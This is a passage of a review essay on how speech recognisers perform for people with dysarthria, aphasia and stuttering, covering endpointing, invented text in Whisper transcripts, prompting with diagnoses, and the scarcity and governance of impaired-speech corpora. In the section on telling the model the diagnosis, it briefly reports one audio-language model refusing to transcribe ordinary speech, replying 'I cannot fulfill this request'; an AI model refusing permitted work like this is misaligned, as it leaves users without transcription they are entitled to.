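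The TORGO results come from people reading sentences such as "Usually minus several buttons", which people are unlikely to say to a phone. Everyday speech would probably give higher error rates, but it is less clear whether the gap would be larger. Patel and colleagues measured how much worse each group did than the best-served one, and on all five recognisers the average difference was smaller when people talked to a machine than when they read. The error rate of native teenagers, the best-served group, was 8 to 17 points higher when they talked to a machine, while that of non-native adults, who had the highest error rates in reading, changed by about three points or less on four of the five recognisers.

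The effect of reading aloud instead of talking freely could differ by condition. People with aphasia don't have to search for words when they read, and that search is a large part of their difficulty, so a reading test might show almost no gap. People with dysarthria use the same weak muscles whether they are reading or talking. Participants talked freely in the three aphasia and parkinsonism studies that report a WER for controls, which is a good reason to trust those gaps more than figures from TORGO.

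The effect of excluding short recordings is harder to predict. Alsayegh and Masood began with 3,154 recordings of the dysarthric speakers and kept 732, mostly because the others contained only a word or two. People who use voice control to switch on a light or call for help often say only a word or two, so the results for longer sentences may not apply to them.

### What semantic scores add

Semantic scores try to measure what WER ignores, namely how much of the message survives. BERTScore, a common one, uses a language model to convert the words of two texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning in context, and then measures how closely the lists match. Zheng and colleagues combined it with two other scores:

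SemScore = 0.40 × entailment + 0.28 × BERTScore + 0.32 × sound similarity

Entailment is a model's estimate of whether the transcript preserves the logical content of the reference sentence. Sound similarity compares the two texts after converting words to a rough pronunciation code. To set the three weights, the team had six people rate how well they could understand the speaker's meaning from the transcripts, then chose the weights that best predicted the ratings.

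In one of their examples, WER and SemScore rank two transcripts in opposite order. The reference sentence is "how do you spell exercise". One system transcribed it as "how do you feel exercise", which has a WER of 20% and a SemScore of 41.8%. Another produced "how to spell exercise", which makes the speaker's request clear but has a WER of 40% and a SemScore of 90.4%.

Transcripts with many wrong words rarely preserve the meaning. Across 29 of the competition's systems, the correlation between WER and SemScore was −0.96, so a system with fewer wrong words nearly always preserved more of the meaning. Alsayegh and Masood found a correlation of −0.95 between WER and BERTScore over individual recordings. Of 1,857 transcripts with at least half the words wrong, only 23 had a BERTScore of 70 or more. In one transcript, "The misguided souls have lost their way" became "The soldiers have lost", with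 a WER of 57% and a BERTScore of 35. For people with severe dysarthria, transcripts lose most of the meaning along with most of the words, so the results are still poor when scored on meaning.

Semantic scores are more useful for comparing systems or groups with similar accuracy. On the second group of 50 speakers in the Illinois data, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 22.8% and large-v2 had 17.8%, but both had a SemScore of 75.9%, so the extra errors apparently had little effect on meaning. When Zheng and colleagues compared conditions, Whisper large-v2 had almost the same WER for speakers with Parkinson's disease (17.1%) and ALS (16.9%), but its SemScore was 78.0% for Parkinson's disease and 74.1% for ALS, so the errors removed more of the meaning for speakers with ALS.

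## Why do recognisers fail on impaired speech?

Speech recognition can fail impaired speakers in three ways. The software may stop listening before the person has finished, the encoder may mishandle unfamiliar sounds, or the decoder may write a common phrase in place of what the person said. The evidence is clearest for the first, because researchers have changed the rule for when to stop listening and measured the difference. Further training on impaired speech also removes many errors, so recognisers evidently get too little of it in their original training, but those experiments rarely show whether the errors came from the encoder or the decoder.

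### Stopping too early

A voice assistant starts listening when it detects a wake word such as "Hey Siri". In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026), two participants with dementia had so much trouble saying the wake word that they recorded very few commands, and the researchers left them out of the accuracy analysis. An error rate calculated this way does not include people who cannot start the system.

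In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested an endpointer at Apple that stops listening when the estimated probability that the speaker has finished passes a threshold. It bases the estimate on the length of the silence and the chance that the latest word ends a command. The standard threshold cut off 3% of commands from the general population, but 23.8% of commands in recordings of 41 people with moderate or severe stutters. Seven of the 41 lost the end of more than half their commands.

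Speakers who blocked more often were cut off more often (correlation 0.64). To find out how long the software would have to wait, the team set higher thresholds using recordings of other people with mild, moderate or severe stutters, then tested those thresholds on the same 41 speakers.

| Threshold set for | Commands cut off | Median delay after speech ends | Delay exceeded by 5% of commands |
|---|---|---|---|
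| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s | 1.27 s |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 s | 2.75 s |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 s | 3.17 s |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 s | 3.84 s |

Recognisers cut off fewer people if they wait longer before they stop listening. For people with speech impairments to be cut off only 3% of the time, the rate for other users, the recogniser has to wait about two seconds after a typical command. A company that applied this delay to everyone would annoy most of its customers, which is a good argument for making it a personal setting.

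Some voice systems still use silence to decide when a speaker has finished. According to *Everything Counts* (2025), OpenAI's documentation indicates that ChatGPT's voice mode works this way. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice-agent set-ups on recordings with hesitations and self-corrections, and the best, GPT-Realtime, interrupted 13.5% of the time. The benchmark does not test impaired speech, which can contain far more silence. Earlier research cited in *AphaVoice* (2026) found that silence makes up about 61% of non-fluent aphasic speech and 21% of healthy speech.

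Developers could use other cues. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) lists grammar, intonation and the lengthening of final sounds, and reports that combinations work better than any single cue. But dysarthria can flatten pitch and stretch sounds, and aphasia can leave a sentence grammatically unfinished, so an endpointer that uses these cues could make new mistakes with people who have either condition. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* that endpointing relies on assumptions about pauses that hold for typical adult conversation.

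Endpointing does not explain most of the accuracy gaps measured so far, because researchers usually send a service complete recordings and people who dictate usually press a button when they finish. Microsoft's default model is an exception, as it stopped at long silences in the 2026 aphasia audit. People using live assistants therefore face cut-offs that the published error rates mostly leave out.

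### Unfamiliar sounds

Few of the recordings used to train encoders contain impaired speech. Alsayegh and Masood argue that the altered sounds and unsteady rate of dysarthria disrupt the patterns recognisers rely on. They add that the distortions differ in kind between types of dysarthria, so training on one type may not help much with another.

*WhisperD* (Akinrintoyo, Abdelhalim and Salomons, 2025) gives examples of Whisper's errors in transcribing people with dementia. Whisper transcribed "bureau" as "biro", "b-roll", "pure" or "do you roll?", and "uh distinct" as "staked", apparently by merging the filler with the next word. It transcribed nothing when a speaker was very quiet.

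Stuttering causes a different pattern of errors. Scored against the intended words, Apple's standard recogniser had an average WER of 4.8% for people with a mild stutter, 13.6% for a moderate one and 49.2% for a severe one. Among the 41 speakers in the endpointing test, 80.9% of the errors were inserted words and 1.6% were deletions. Repeated parts of words correlated strongly with WER (0.85), but blocks did not reliably correlate with it. Lea and colleagues explain that the recogniser often transcribes a repeated syllable as a whole word, so "be- be- become" gains two extra words. So blocks seem to affect mainly endpointing, and repetitions mainly transcription.

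Retraining gives better evidence that unfamiliarity is a cause. Akinrintoyo and colleagues trained Whisper further on about 11 hours of speech from people with dementia, and the medium-sized model's WER fell from 39% to 24% on speakers who were not in the training data. The result doesn't show which part of the model was at fault, since they adjusted the encoder and the decoder together.

In *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR*, Muller and Roberts (2026) changed only the encoder, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable weights to a model and leaves the original weights alone. On UASpeech, the collection of single English words, this cut the character error rate (WER calculated on characters) of the recogniser Qwen3-ASR by up to 9.2 percentage points. The same method gave no reliable improvement on Mandarin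 sentences. When they adapted only the layers nearest the input, the error rate on UASpeech rose by 9.9 points. Changing how the encoder represents impaired speech can help, but the benefit depends on which layers are adapted and which recordings are used.

Variation in a person's own speech could make the mismatch worse. Of 61 people who stutter in Lea and colleagues' survey, 40 said their speech changes from day to day, and 34 said it changes within a day. Recordings made on a good morning may not represent the person's speech that evening. The effect on a recogniser's accuracy is an inference, because the team did not compare the same person's error rates across days.

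### The pull of likely text

A recogniser has to weigh what it hears against what people usually say. Many older systems, including the kind Apple tested, compare candidate transcripts W for the audio X with a score of roughly this form:

score(W) = log P(X | W) + λ log P(W) − β |W|

P(X | W) measures how well the sounds fit the words, P(W) measures how likely the words are as text, and |W| is the number of words. Engineers choose λ, the weight on P(W), and β, the penalty for each word. If λ is high, the recogniser can choose a common sentence over the unusual one a person with slurred speech actually said, even if the common one fits the sounds less well.

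Lea and colleagues found that a higher λ helped people who stutter, though one might expect a lower λ to suit impaired speech better. When they raised both this weight on likely text and the penalty for extra words, average WER for the 41 speakers fell from 25.4% to 12.4%. Removing repeated words from the finished transcript lowered it to 9.9%. The extra syllables in stuttered speech make unlikely word sequences, so a stronger preference for likely text removes them. But the recordings were mostly short commands to an assistant, which are easy to predict. The same settings might work badly for somebody dictating an unusual name or a poem.

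In newer systems, where the decoder generates text piece by piece, the preference for likely text is built into the network and harder to adjust. Muller and Roberts found that the badly adapted version of their model sometimes produced fluent text that was typical of the training collection but had nothing to do with the recording, while the unadapted model transcribed the same recordings correctly. They call this "language-prior takeover" and present it as a hypothesis. They had not altered the decoder, so the change must have started with the codes it received from the encoder.

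The interpretability study *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found that expectations from context also arise inside the encoder, where they can override the acoustic evidence. The distinction between an encoder that handles sound and a decoder that handles language is therefore also too simple.

### Invented sentences

The best-known evidence on invented text in transcripts of impaired speech comes from *Careless Whisper* by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), which appeared at the fairness conference FAccT. They cut AphasiaBank recordings of 437 people into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, 5,335 from people with aphasia and 7,805 from controls. They ran the segments through Whisper in April and May 2023.

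To avoid checking all 13,140 transcripts against the audio, the researchers used a program to find segments likely to contain invented text. Whisper's invented text tended to change between runs, while its correct text stayed much the same. The program therefore picked out segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and which had more words than the human transcript, and the researchers checked these by hand. One speaker had said "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and in May it added one about dipping sticks in egg wash.

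They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4% of the total. Some segments were affected in both runs, so 312 transcripts contained invented text, about 1.2% of all those produced. The team judged 38% of the 312 harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and false authority, such as thanking viewers or giving a web address, in 8%. The team judged only the text, and the study did not track what happened to any speaker as a result.

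The rate of invented text was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for controls (p = 0.019). In a subset matched on age, sex, race, education and other characteristics, the rates were 1.8% and 1.1%. These figures are probably too low, because the method misses any invented text that was the same in both transcriptions, and the team did not count text in other languages.

Koenecke and colleagues suggest that long pauses are responsible. Software classed an average of 41% of each segment from people with aphasia as silence or background noise, compared with 15% for controls. The share was only slightly higher in affected segments than in the rest: 42.4% against 40.6% among people with aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% among controls.

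The statistical model in "Careless Whisper" supports the pause explanation less than is often claimed. With other factors held equal, moving from 15% to 41% non-vocal audio multiplies the odds of invented text by about 1.28. But each extra word also raises the odds by about 6%, and people with aphasia said only 12 words per segment on average, compared with 16 for controls. Their shorter segments lower their odds by about a fifth, which roughly cancels the effect of the pauses. A separate term for having aphasia accounts for most of the gap between the groups. It multiplies the odds by about 1.44 but falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Pauses do seem to make invented text more likely, but something else about aphasic speech may matter as much.

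The researchers ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, found no comparable invented text, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, which biased the test against Whisper, and the other systems could have failed on different segments. More recent models from other companies can also invent text. Gemini, for example, produced a 4,000-word transcript of an eight-word sentence.

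### Attempts to stop the inventions

Whisper improved within months. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments in December 2023, it still produced invented text for 12 of them, nine from people with aphasia. Of 250 segments drawn at random, one had new invented text.

In *CrisperWhisper*, Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (2024) then tested their own version of Whisper on the same problem recordings. It produced no harmful inventions, but it got stuck repeating text on 10 recordings. Deleting words with an estimated duration under 50 milliseconds removed these loops. Wagner and colleagues had trained the model to write down fillers and repetitions, changed how it divides text into pieces, and included some recordings of pure noise with empty transcripts. Any of these changes could have helped. An earlier Whisper had also done unusually badly on these recordings, so almost any later version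 would probably have done somewhat better.

Experiments on audio without speech show more directly that Whisper writes text when there is nothing to transcribe. Zolkepli (2026) reports in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise. Whisper is designed to discard a segment if it gives "no speech" a high probability and has low confidence in its text. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that invented text often has high confidence and so passes this check. They attribute the invented text to training audio from the internet, where silence or music may be paired with unrelated text. This is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining Whisper without such audio.

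Zolkepli trained Whisper further on recordings without speech, for which the right answer is an empty transcript, and on spoken versions of phrases it tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". Aparin and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged, but found features in the encoder's activity that predict invented text and shifted them in the opposite direction while the model ran. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) made a similar correction in the decoder, but only when Whisper's estimate indicated that there might be no speech.

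| Study | Test audio without speech | Invented text before | Invented text after | Cost on real speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zolkepli | Room noise | 61.9% | 2.4% | WER on audiobooks up from 3.5% to 4.1% |
| Zolkepli | Real recordings with no voices | 99.9% | 47.8% | Same model |
| Aparin and colleagues | Everyday sounds | 86.9% | 27.3% | Small rise in WER |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Everyday sounds, average over three model sizes | 31.3% | 3.7% | WER up by 0.3 to 4.4 points; 0.4% to 10% of speech wrongly rejected |

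The table shows that corrections in either the encoder or the decoder can reduce inventions, which makes it unlikely that the decoder alone causes them. It does not show which method is best, because the starting rates differ so much. The studies used different sounds and different rules for what counts as output.

None of the figures in the table comes from impaired speech. A pause in the middle of a sentence is harder to handle than a clip with no speech. In Koenecke and colleagues' examples, Whisper usually transcribed the real words well and then added a sentence, so a filter that rejects whole segments would discard the real words along with the invented ones.

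Zolkepli's tests also show a risk for people who stutter. A Malaysian version of Whisper, trained partly on recordings without speech, was the best of five models at producing no text when nobody spoke. But it also produced no text for 58% of clips in which a sound or word was deliberately repeated, and it recovered only 41.1% of phrases that were actually spoken, compared with 69.8% for the original Whisper. The repeated clips were artificial, so the effect on real stuttering is a guess, but developers should check for it before releasing a model trained this way.

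### Telling the model the diagnosis

Some newer recognisers take written instructions along with the audio, so a user or clinic could tell them about the speaker's condition. Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, tested this with ten models on 11,218 recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project. Some prompts only asked for a transcript, some gave the speaker's diagnosis, and the most detailed included a clinician's ratings of features such as breathiness and blurred consonants.

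The extra information changed WER by less than one percentage point for four models. Five got significantly worse, one by 20 points. Another of the five began refusing to transcribe speech, including about half of the short commands meant for a digital assistant, with replies such as "I cannot fulfill this request". Only Audio Flamingo 3 improved greatly, with WER falling from 49.5% to about 16%. Without a prompt, it had been describing the audio instead of transcribing it, and any clear instruction fixed that.

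The team then gave two models either the wrong speaker's diagnosis and ratings or unrelated text of the same length. Unrelated text harmed transcription almost as much as the clinical details on both models, while extra transcription instructions of the same length had little effect. So the models were reacting to the added text and made no real use of its information about the speaker.

Training worked much better. Moure and colleagues adapted the Voxtral-Small model with LoRA and tested it on speakers it had not been trained on. Training on the recordings alone cut the word error rate from 13.9% to 6.7%. Adding clinical details to the training gave 6.6%, a difference well within chance, and the resulting model did equally well when given the wrong speaker's details. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the recordings of impaired speech. A smaller model's error rate fell from 30.2%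 to 20.4% with or without the details, although it did very slightly better with correct details than with wrong ones.

Moure and colleagues did find that clinical details helped on the hardest recordings. On recordings where the model trained on audio alone had a WER above 40%, adding the details lowered WER by 11.7 points. Using them only on hard recordings would cut the overall WER from 6.65% to 5.99%, but this would require knowing in advance which recordings the audio-only model will get wrong. Selecting recordings on which one model failed also favours any model compared with it, so part of this benefit could come from the selection.

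The training halved Voxtral's errors even though the team kept its speech encoder fixed. The encoder's codes must therefore have contained much of the information needed to recognise the words, but the rest of the model had not learned to use it. Muller and Roberts also reduced errors on English words by changing the encoder and keeping the decoder fixed. Neither component seems to be solely responsible for the failures, and training on impaired speech reduced errors in both cases.

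Some of the gain may come from training on sentences that also appeared in the test. Moure and colleagues kept speakers separate between training and testing, but different people in this collection read some of the same prompts. About two-thirds of the rated recordings came from people with Parkinson's disease and none from people who had had a stroke. Only 21 came from people with severe impairment, so the 6.6% figure doesn't show what training could do for severe dysarthria.

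## What recordings of impaired speech exist, and why are there so few?

Researchers outside the large technology companies can probably obtain between 500 and 1,000 hours of recorded speech from people with speech impairments. By comparison, OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio. Google has about 1,400 hours of atypical speech but keeps it private. Some of the shortage comes from the conditions themselves, but much of it comes from the cost of transcription, privacy concerns and companies' reluctance to share recordings.

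### Dysarthria and aphasia

TORGO and UASpeech, the two English corpora (collections of recordings, usually with transcripts) used in most research on dysarthria, are small and have serious flaws as tests. Singh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, put TORGO at about 23 hours, including the seven control speakers.

AphasiaBank, which supplied the recordings for the 2026 audit of six services, is large for this field. Users need a password, which the archive gives to approved researchers and clinicians.

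The Speech Accessibility Project, which the University of Illinois runs with Apple, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, is the most ambitious attempt to improve on earlier collections. According to Singh and colleagues, the first release went to six participating institutions in October 2023 and contained recordings of 253 people, all with Parkinson's disease. The project reserved 42 of them for testing, and the other 211 supplied about 175 hours of speech. Two-thirds of the material was commands like those people give Siri or Alexa, and only 11% was spontaneous speech, so it suited voice assistants better than captioning. The competition that Zheng and colleagues ran in 2025 used over 400 hours from more than 500 people with a wider range of conditions, and the project reports that 22 teams entered.

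The Speech Accessibility Project was late to include people who stutter. In July 2025, it announced that it would recruit them with AImpower.org, a US non-profit that works with people who stutter on speech technology (*Project partnering with AImpower.org to recruit people who stutter*, 2025).

### Stuttering

Most stuttering corpora were first collected for purposes other than speech recognition. FluencyBank, from the same family of archives as AphasiaBank, was created for research and for teaching speech therapists. *FluencyBank English Voices-AWS Corpus*, by Bernstein Ratner, Margulis and Baer, lists 38 adults on video. The archive also includes 22 children, but only about 3.5 hours are transcribed.

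*SEP-28k* (2021) describes 28,000 three-second clips, about 23 hours in all, cut from public podcasts about stuttering. Each clip has labels for events such as blocks and repeated sounds, but there are no transcripts, so anyone training a recogniser on the clips would have to transcribe them first. The paper does not report the number of speakers.

LibriStutter has 20 hours of transcribed speech, none of it from people who stutter. It consists of audiobook recordings by 50 fluent readers, with artificial repetitions and drawn-out sounds inserted. Li and Wu (2024) report in *Towards Fair and Inclusive Speech Recognition for Stuttering* that its transcripts replace each stutter with a placeholder.

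Two newer corpora cover other languages. *Boli* (Batra, Narang and colleagues, 2025) describes about 2.5 hours of recordings of people who stutter in India, in six languages including Hindi, Bengali and English. Anyone can download them from Project Boli's *Access the collected data* page. *AS-70* (Gong, Xue and colleagues, 2024) introduced speech researchers to the larger corpus, which is in Mandarin. It is also called StammerTalk, after the community of people who stutter that made it.

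| Corpus | Speakers with an impairment | Amount | Condition | Language | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | 8 | 23 hours, including controls | Dysarthria | English | Public |
| UASpeech | 16 | 455 different words per speaker | Dysarthria | English | On request |
| AphasiaBank | 321 in the 2026 audit | Interviews | Aphasia | Mainly English | Password |
| Speech Accessibility Project | Over 500 in the 2025 competition | Over 400 hours | Parkinson's disease and others | English | By application |
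| FluencyBank | 38 adults, 22 children | 3.5 hours with transcripts | Stuttering | English | Part open, part by password |
| SEP-28k | Not reported | 23 hours, no transcripts | Stuttering | English | Public |
| AS-70 / StammerTalk | 66 in the public version | 43 hours | Stuttering | Mandarin | Free, after accepting conditions |
| Boli | 28 | 2.5 hours | Stuttering | Six languages | Public |

The corpora in the table whose size is given in hours total about 495 hours, or one hour for every 1,400 used to train Whisper. UASpeech and AphasiaBank would probably add a few hundred more. *I Want to Publicize My Stutter* (Li and Wu, 2024) reports that Google's Project Euphonia, which lets people with speech impairments record themselves through a website, had gathered over 1,400 hours. That is still only 0.2% of Whisper's total.

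The comparison exaggerates the problem in one way, because a recogniser already trained on fluent speech needs far less impaired speech to improve. Whisper improved markedly after further training on only 11 hours of speech from people with dementia. The comparison also leaves out any impaired speech that happened to be in Whisper's original training audio. If people who stutter supplied 1% of that audio, in line with their share of the population, they would account for 6,800 hours. Radford and colleagues published a breakdown by language, so outsiders can't tell how much they actually supplied. I suspect it was well below 1%, since people who avoid speaking in public rarely appear in online video.

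### Corpora made for fairness research

To compare groups, an auditor needs recordings labelled by group. Companies have built corpora for that purpose, but the labels usually omit disability. Meta's *Casual Conversations* (2021) has videos of about 3,000 paid participants, labelled with age, gender and skin tone. Meta's *Fair-Speech* (2024), built specifically to test speech recognisers, has recordings of 593 people in the United States, who gave details such as age, gender, ethnicity and whether they considered themselves native English speakers. At the general rate of stuttering, about six of the 593 would stutter, but the labels do not identify them.

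The second version of *Casual Conversations*, from 2023, is an exception. It covers more than 5,000 people in seven countries, and their self-reported details include disability. This is an improvement, but a general disability label helps someone auditing speech recognition only if it also shows whether the condition affects speech.

Better documentation would at least expose such gaps. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets* (Papakyriakopoulos, Choi and colleagues, 2023), a FAccT paper, provides a questionnaire for people who build speech corpora. It extends the datasheet, an earlier, general form that records where a dataset came from and what it contains. The paper lists speech impairment, along with accent and dialect, as a dimension on which training data lack diversity. The questionnaire covers which "linguistic subpopulations" are in the corpus, how its makers identified them and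 how much of the speech comes from each. It also covers how well the transcribers knew the speakers' way of talking and what the speakers had consented to.

A dataset maker who took the questionnaire seriously would have to state how many hours of speech came from people with dysarthria or a stutter, or admit to not knowing. But the questionnaire is voluntary, and a maker could answer the question about subpopulations with only a list of accents. Some of the questions would be hard to answer even for existing stuttering corpora. According to the comparison in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026), neither Boli nor LibriStutter reports who labelled the recordings.

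### Why recordings are scarce

Reading sentences aloud for an hour is much harder for somebody with weak speech muscles than for a fluent speaker, and dysarthria can get worse with fatigue. This may limit the size of corpora, though the evidence is indirect. Contributors to the first Speech Accessibility Project release averaged about 50 minutes each, and StammerTalk's participants averaged 33 minutes, but the organisers may not have asked for more.

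Some conditions are also rare. A project that wants hundreds of speakers with ALS, for example, has to recruit across a whole country. Stuttering is common, yet the English corpora hold a few dozen identified speakers, more likely because people who stutter are reluctant to speak. In a survey reported in *Govern With, Not For* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), about 62% of Chinese respondents who stutter and 53% of American ones said they often or always avoided speaking situations because of their stutter. Recordings from willing volunteers may also be unusable. Batra and colleagues recorded 67 people for Boli and kept 28.

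Transcribing impaired speech is slow and requires training. Gong and colleagues found that annotators took about three times as long over stuttered speech as over fluent speech. Labelling the stutters is even harder. The annotators of the SEP-28k dataset, who had written instructions and audio examples but were not clinicians, each judged which kinds of stutter a clip contained. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.62 for repeated words, 0.40 for repeated sounds, 0.25 for blocks and 0.11 for drawn-out sounds. According to Tang and colleagues, two researchers who stutter later reviewed 2,621 of the clips and changed the labels on more than a quarter.

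The disagreement matters less for speech recognition than those numbers suggest. A recogniser built to output the intended words needs a transcript of those words, and two listeners can agree on "I want a drink" while disagreeing about whether the pause before it was a block. Software that detects or counts stutters does need labels of stuttering events, as does verbatim transcription.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a recording reveals both who the speaker is and that they have a health condition. The teams behind the Mandarin corpus and FluencyBank removed names and other identifying details by hand, which is laborious, and a voice is still recognisable without a name. Li, Liu and colleagues asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, how worried they were about three possible misuses of their recordings. Worry about leaks of private information averaged 3.82 in China and 3.48 in the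 United States, and worry about harmful AI-generated content made from the recordings averaged 3.95 and 3.65. Worry about technology that discriminates against people who stutter scored about the same. Privacy law adds further burdens, particularly when recordings cross a border.

Companies have the money and the users to solve several of these problems, but they keep most of what they collect. Besides Google's 1,400 hours, Apple has the recordings of people who stutter that Lea and colleagues used to test its voice assistant. Li and Wu note that companies treat such recordings as highly sensitive and seldom let outside researchers use them. Protecting contributors is a good reason for this policy, but it may also suit the companies, because it prevents competitors from using the data and outsiders from repeating the companies' tests. Competitors can fund a shared collection when a university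 holds it, as five do with the Speech Accessibility Project.

Finally, most recordings are collected in English. Five of the eight stuttering corpora that Tang and colleagues compare are wholly English, and one of those is a relabelled part of another. The other three are Boli, the Mandarin corpus and a German corpus with 37 speakers. English recordings may not be a good substitute for recordings in other languages. Repeated words and phrases made up 42% of the labelled stutters in the Mandarin conversations and 16% of those in the English corpus SEP-28k, while repeated sounds made up 9% and 14%. Labelling explains some of this difference, because SEP-28k's annotators marked whole clips and counted every "um" as a stutter, while StammerTalk's marked individual characters. But Li and Wu think that stuttering itself may differ between Chinese and English. If so, English training data would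 not prepare a model for some of the patterns in Mandarin.

### StammerTalk

StammerTalk began in early 2020 as a podcast by and for Chinese speakers who stutter, and grew into an online community with hundreds of members. It has no budget, paid staff or legal status in any country. In December 2022 its core team discussed the lack of recordings of stuttered Chinese speech with one of the two researchers who later wrote about the project, and decided to make a corpus themselves.

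Recording ran from January to November 2023. Two volunteers, both of whom stutter, met each of 70 participants by video call for an hour. They talked for half an hour about the participant's life, interests and experience of stuttering, and then the participant read 200 voice commands. Each participant received 100 yuan (about $14) and a small gift. Li and Wu report that participants cared more about helping the community and meeting others who stutter than about the money, and that many enjoyed the conversations enough to run over time.

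A commercial company transcribed the recordings without charge. No guidelines existed for labelling stuttered Chinese, so the volunteers adapted English ones with advice from speech therapists and others who stutter. They revised the guidelines three times with two of the company's annotators. A StammerTalk leader, Rong Gong, then checked every transcript. The community insisted on verbatim transcripts that keep each repetition, partly because it did not want software to erase stuttering from the record. The published version also has transcripts of the intended words.

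The full dataset has about 50 hours of speech from 72 people, including the two volunteers, with 28,310 labelled stutters. The public version has 43 hours from 66 speakers, according to StammerTalk's dataset page, because some participants' consent did not cover publication.

Most people in the recordings stuttered less when reading commands than in conversation. Li and Wu classed speakers by the share of characters they stuttered on, counting anything over 20% as severe. In conversation, 21 participants were mild, 42 moderate and 7 severe. When reading commands, 47 were mild, 19 moderate and 4 severe, though at least one person stuttered on every character.

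Li and Wu also ran Whisper large-v3 on the recordings and measured character error rates, which suit Chinese better than word error rates. Scored against the words speakers intended, Whisper's error rate in conversation was 10.7% for mild stutters, 13.5% for moderate ones and 19.5% for severe ones. For commands, the rates were 23.0%, 28.4% and 66.5%. Nearly two-thirds of the errors in severe stutterers' commands were inserted characters, the same pattern Apple's researchers found in English. When Li and Wu scored severe stutterers' conversations against the verbatim transcripts instead, the error rate rose from 19.5% to 31.3%, because Whisper had left out many of the repetitions.

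The 66.5% error rate comes from only four people. The team describes Whisper's results as significantly worse than on ordinary Mandarin, quoting error rates of 12.8% and 7.7% from two public tests. The 10.7% for mild stutters lies between those two, and no fluent speakers did the same tasks, so the corpus gives good evidence that errors rise with severity but weak evidence about the size of the gap between stuttered and fluent speech. Some of the stutters in the dictation half are also deliberate, because the volunteers asked anyone who read too fluently to stutter on purpose or read the list again. Nobody has shown that a recogniser handles deliberate and involuntary stutters alike.

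*Our Collective Voices* (2025), a FAccT paper on the same corpus, tested recognisers on the recordings and then used the data to train them further. It concludes that the corpus helps both to measure and to reduce what it calls fluency bias, the tendency of recognisers to work best for fluent speakers. A year earlier, Gong and colleagues had similarly found that further training significantly improved Whisper and HuBERT, an older speech model from Meta.

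The two volunteers took part in every session. If a researcher repeating such an experiment split the recordings into training and test sets by session, without removing the volunteers' speech, the model would be tested partly on voices it was trained on. That speech must make up roughly a fifth of the 50 hours, since the 70 participants averaged 33 minutes each, or 38.5 hours in total. If participants read the same 200 commands, the test set could also repeat commands from the training set.

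### Who should control the recordings

StammerTalk's organisers found their data hard to manage even though they had collected it themselves. Two of them told Li, Liu and colleagues that it took nearly a year and a lot of legal help before they could share the recordings with researchers outside China. For their paper at the AI ethics conference AIES, Li, Liu and colleagues interviewed eight advocates and experts, six of whom stutter, then surveyed 83 people who stutter in China and 66 in the United States.

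The interviews are most useful on how consent works in practice. The co-founder of a long-established archive of disfluent speech described detailed consent forms, password protection and a rule that users must ask permission. She had refused a request to use the recordings in an art installation, because contributors had not given them for that purpose, and had deleted one person's recordings on request years after they were made. Volunteers had far fewer resources. The organiser of a public library of stuttered voices had taken most of its release form from ChatGPT because he lacked time. The form's broad wording allowed uses he had not thought of, including by technology companies.

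The advocates proposed letting each contributor choose a level of consent, such as sharing audio but not video, or giving access to researchers but not the public. They also wanted regular updates on what was done with the recordings. One advocate had contributed to a speech study and never heard the results.

The survey asked people to rate what would make them more willing to contribute, with 5 as the most important. Knowing who has access scored 4.30 in China and 4.27 in the United States. Payment scored lowest in both countries, at 3.37 in China and 2.67 in the United States. Respondents in both countries preferred to share with universities and stuttering charities, and were warier of companies and the media.

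The two groups differed most on how acceptable it would be to use their recordings to develop commercial products. Chinese respondents averaged 4.31 and Americans 3.20. Li and colleagues emphasise that the groups were similar overall, despite stronger stigma in China. That is fair for most questions, though age may explain some of the remaining differences. Nearly two-thirds of the Chinese respondents were between 25 and 34, compared with 29% of the Americans, and a quarter of the Americans were 45 or older.

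The team recruited through advocacy and support groups, so the respondents were already engaged with the issue. People who hide a stutter from colleagues probably worry more about leaks. Only 13 of the 149 respondents described their stutter as severe, and recognisers handle severe stutters worst.

Most of what respondents wanted costs money for as long as the corpus exists, since somebody has to vet users, send updates and delete recordings on request. A one-off research grant rarely covers that. The conditions may also slow down the technology that contributors most want improved, because somebody has to decide on each company's request for access. I think the protections are worth the expense and delay if people would otherwise not contribute at all, but the survey did not measure how many would refuse without them.

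### Who should label them

AImpower.org has since begun recording English speakers in the same way. *Company seeks stammering samples to train AI*, a notice from the British stammering charity Stamma, offers £35 for a one-hour video call with conversation and voice commands. In their 2026 paper, Tang and colleagues used recordings from 51 English speakers to ask who should decide what counts as a stutter.

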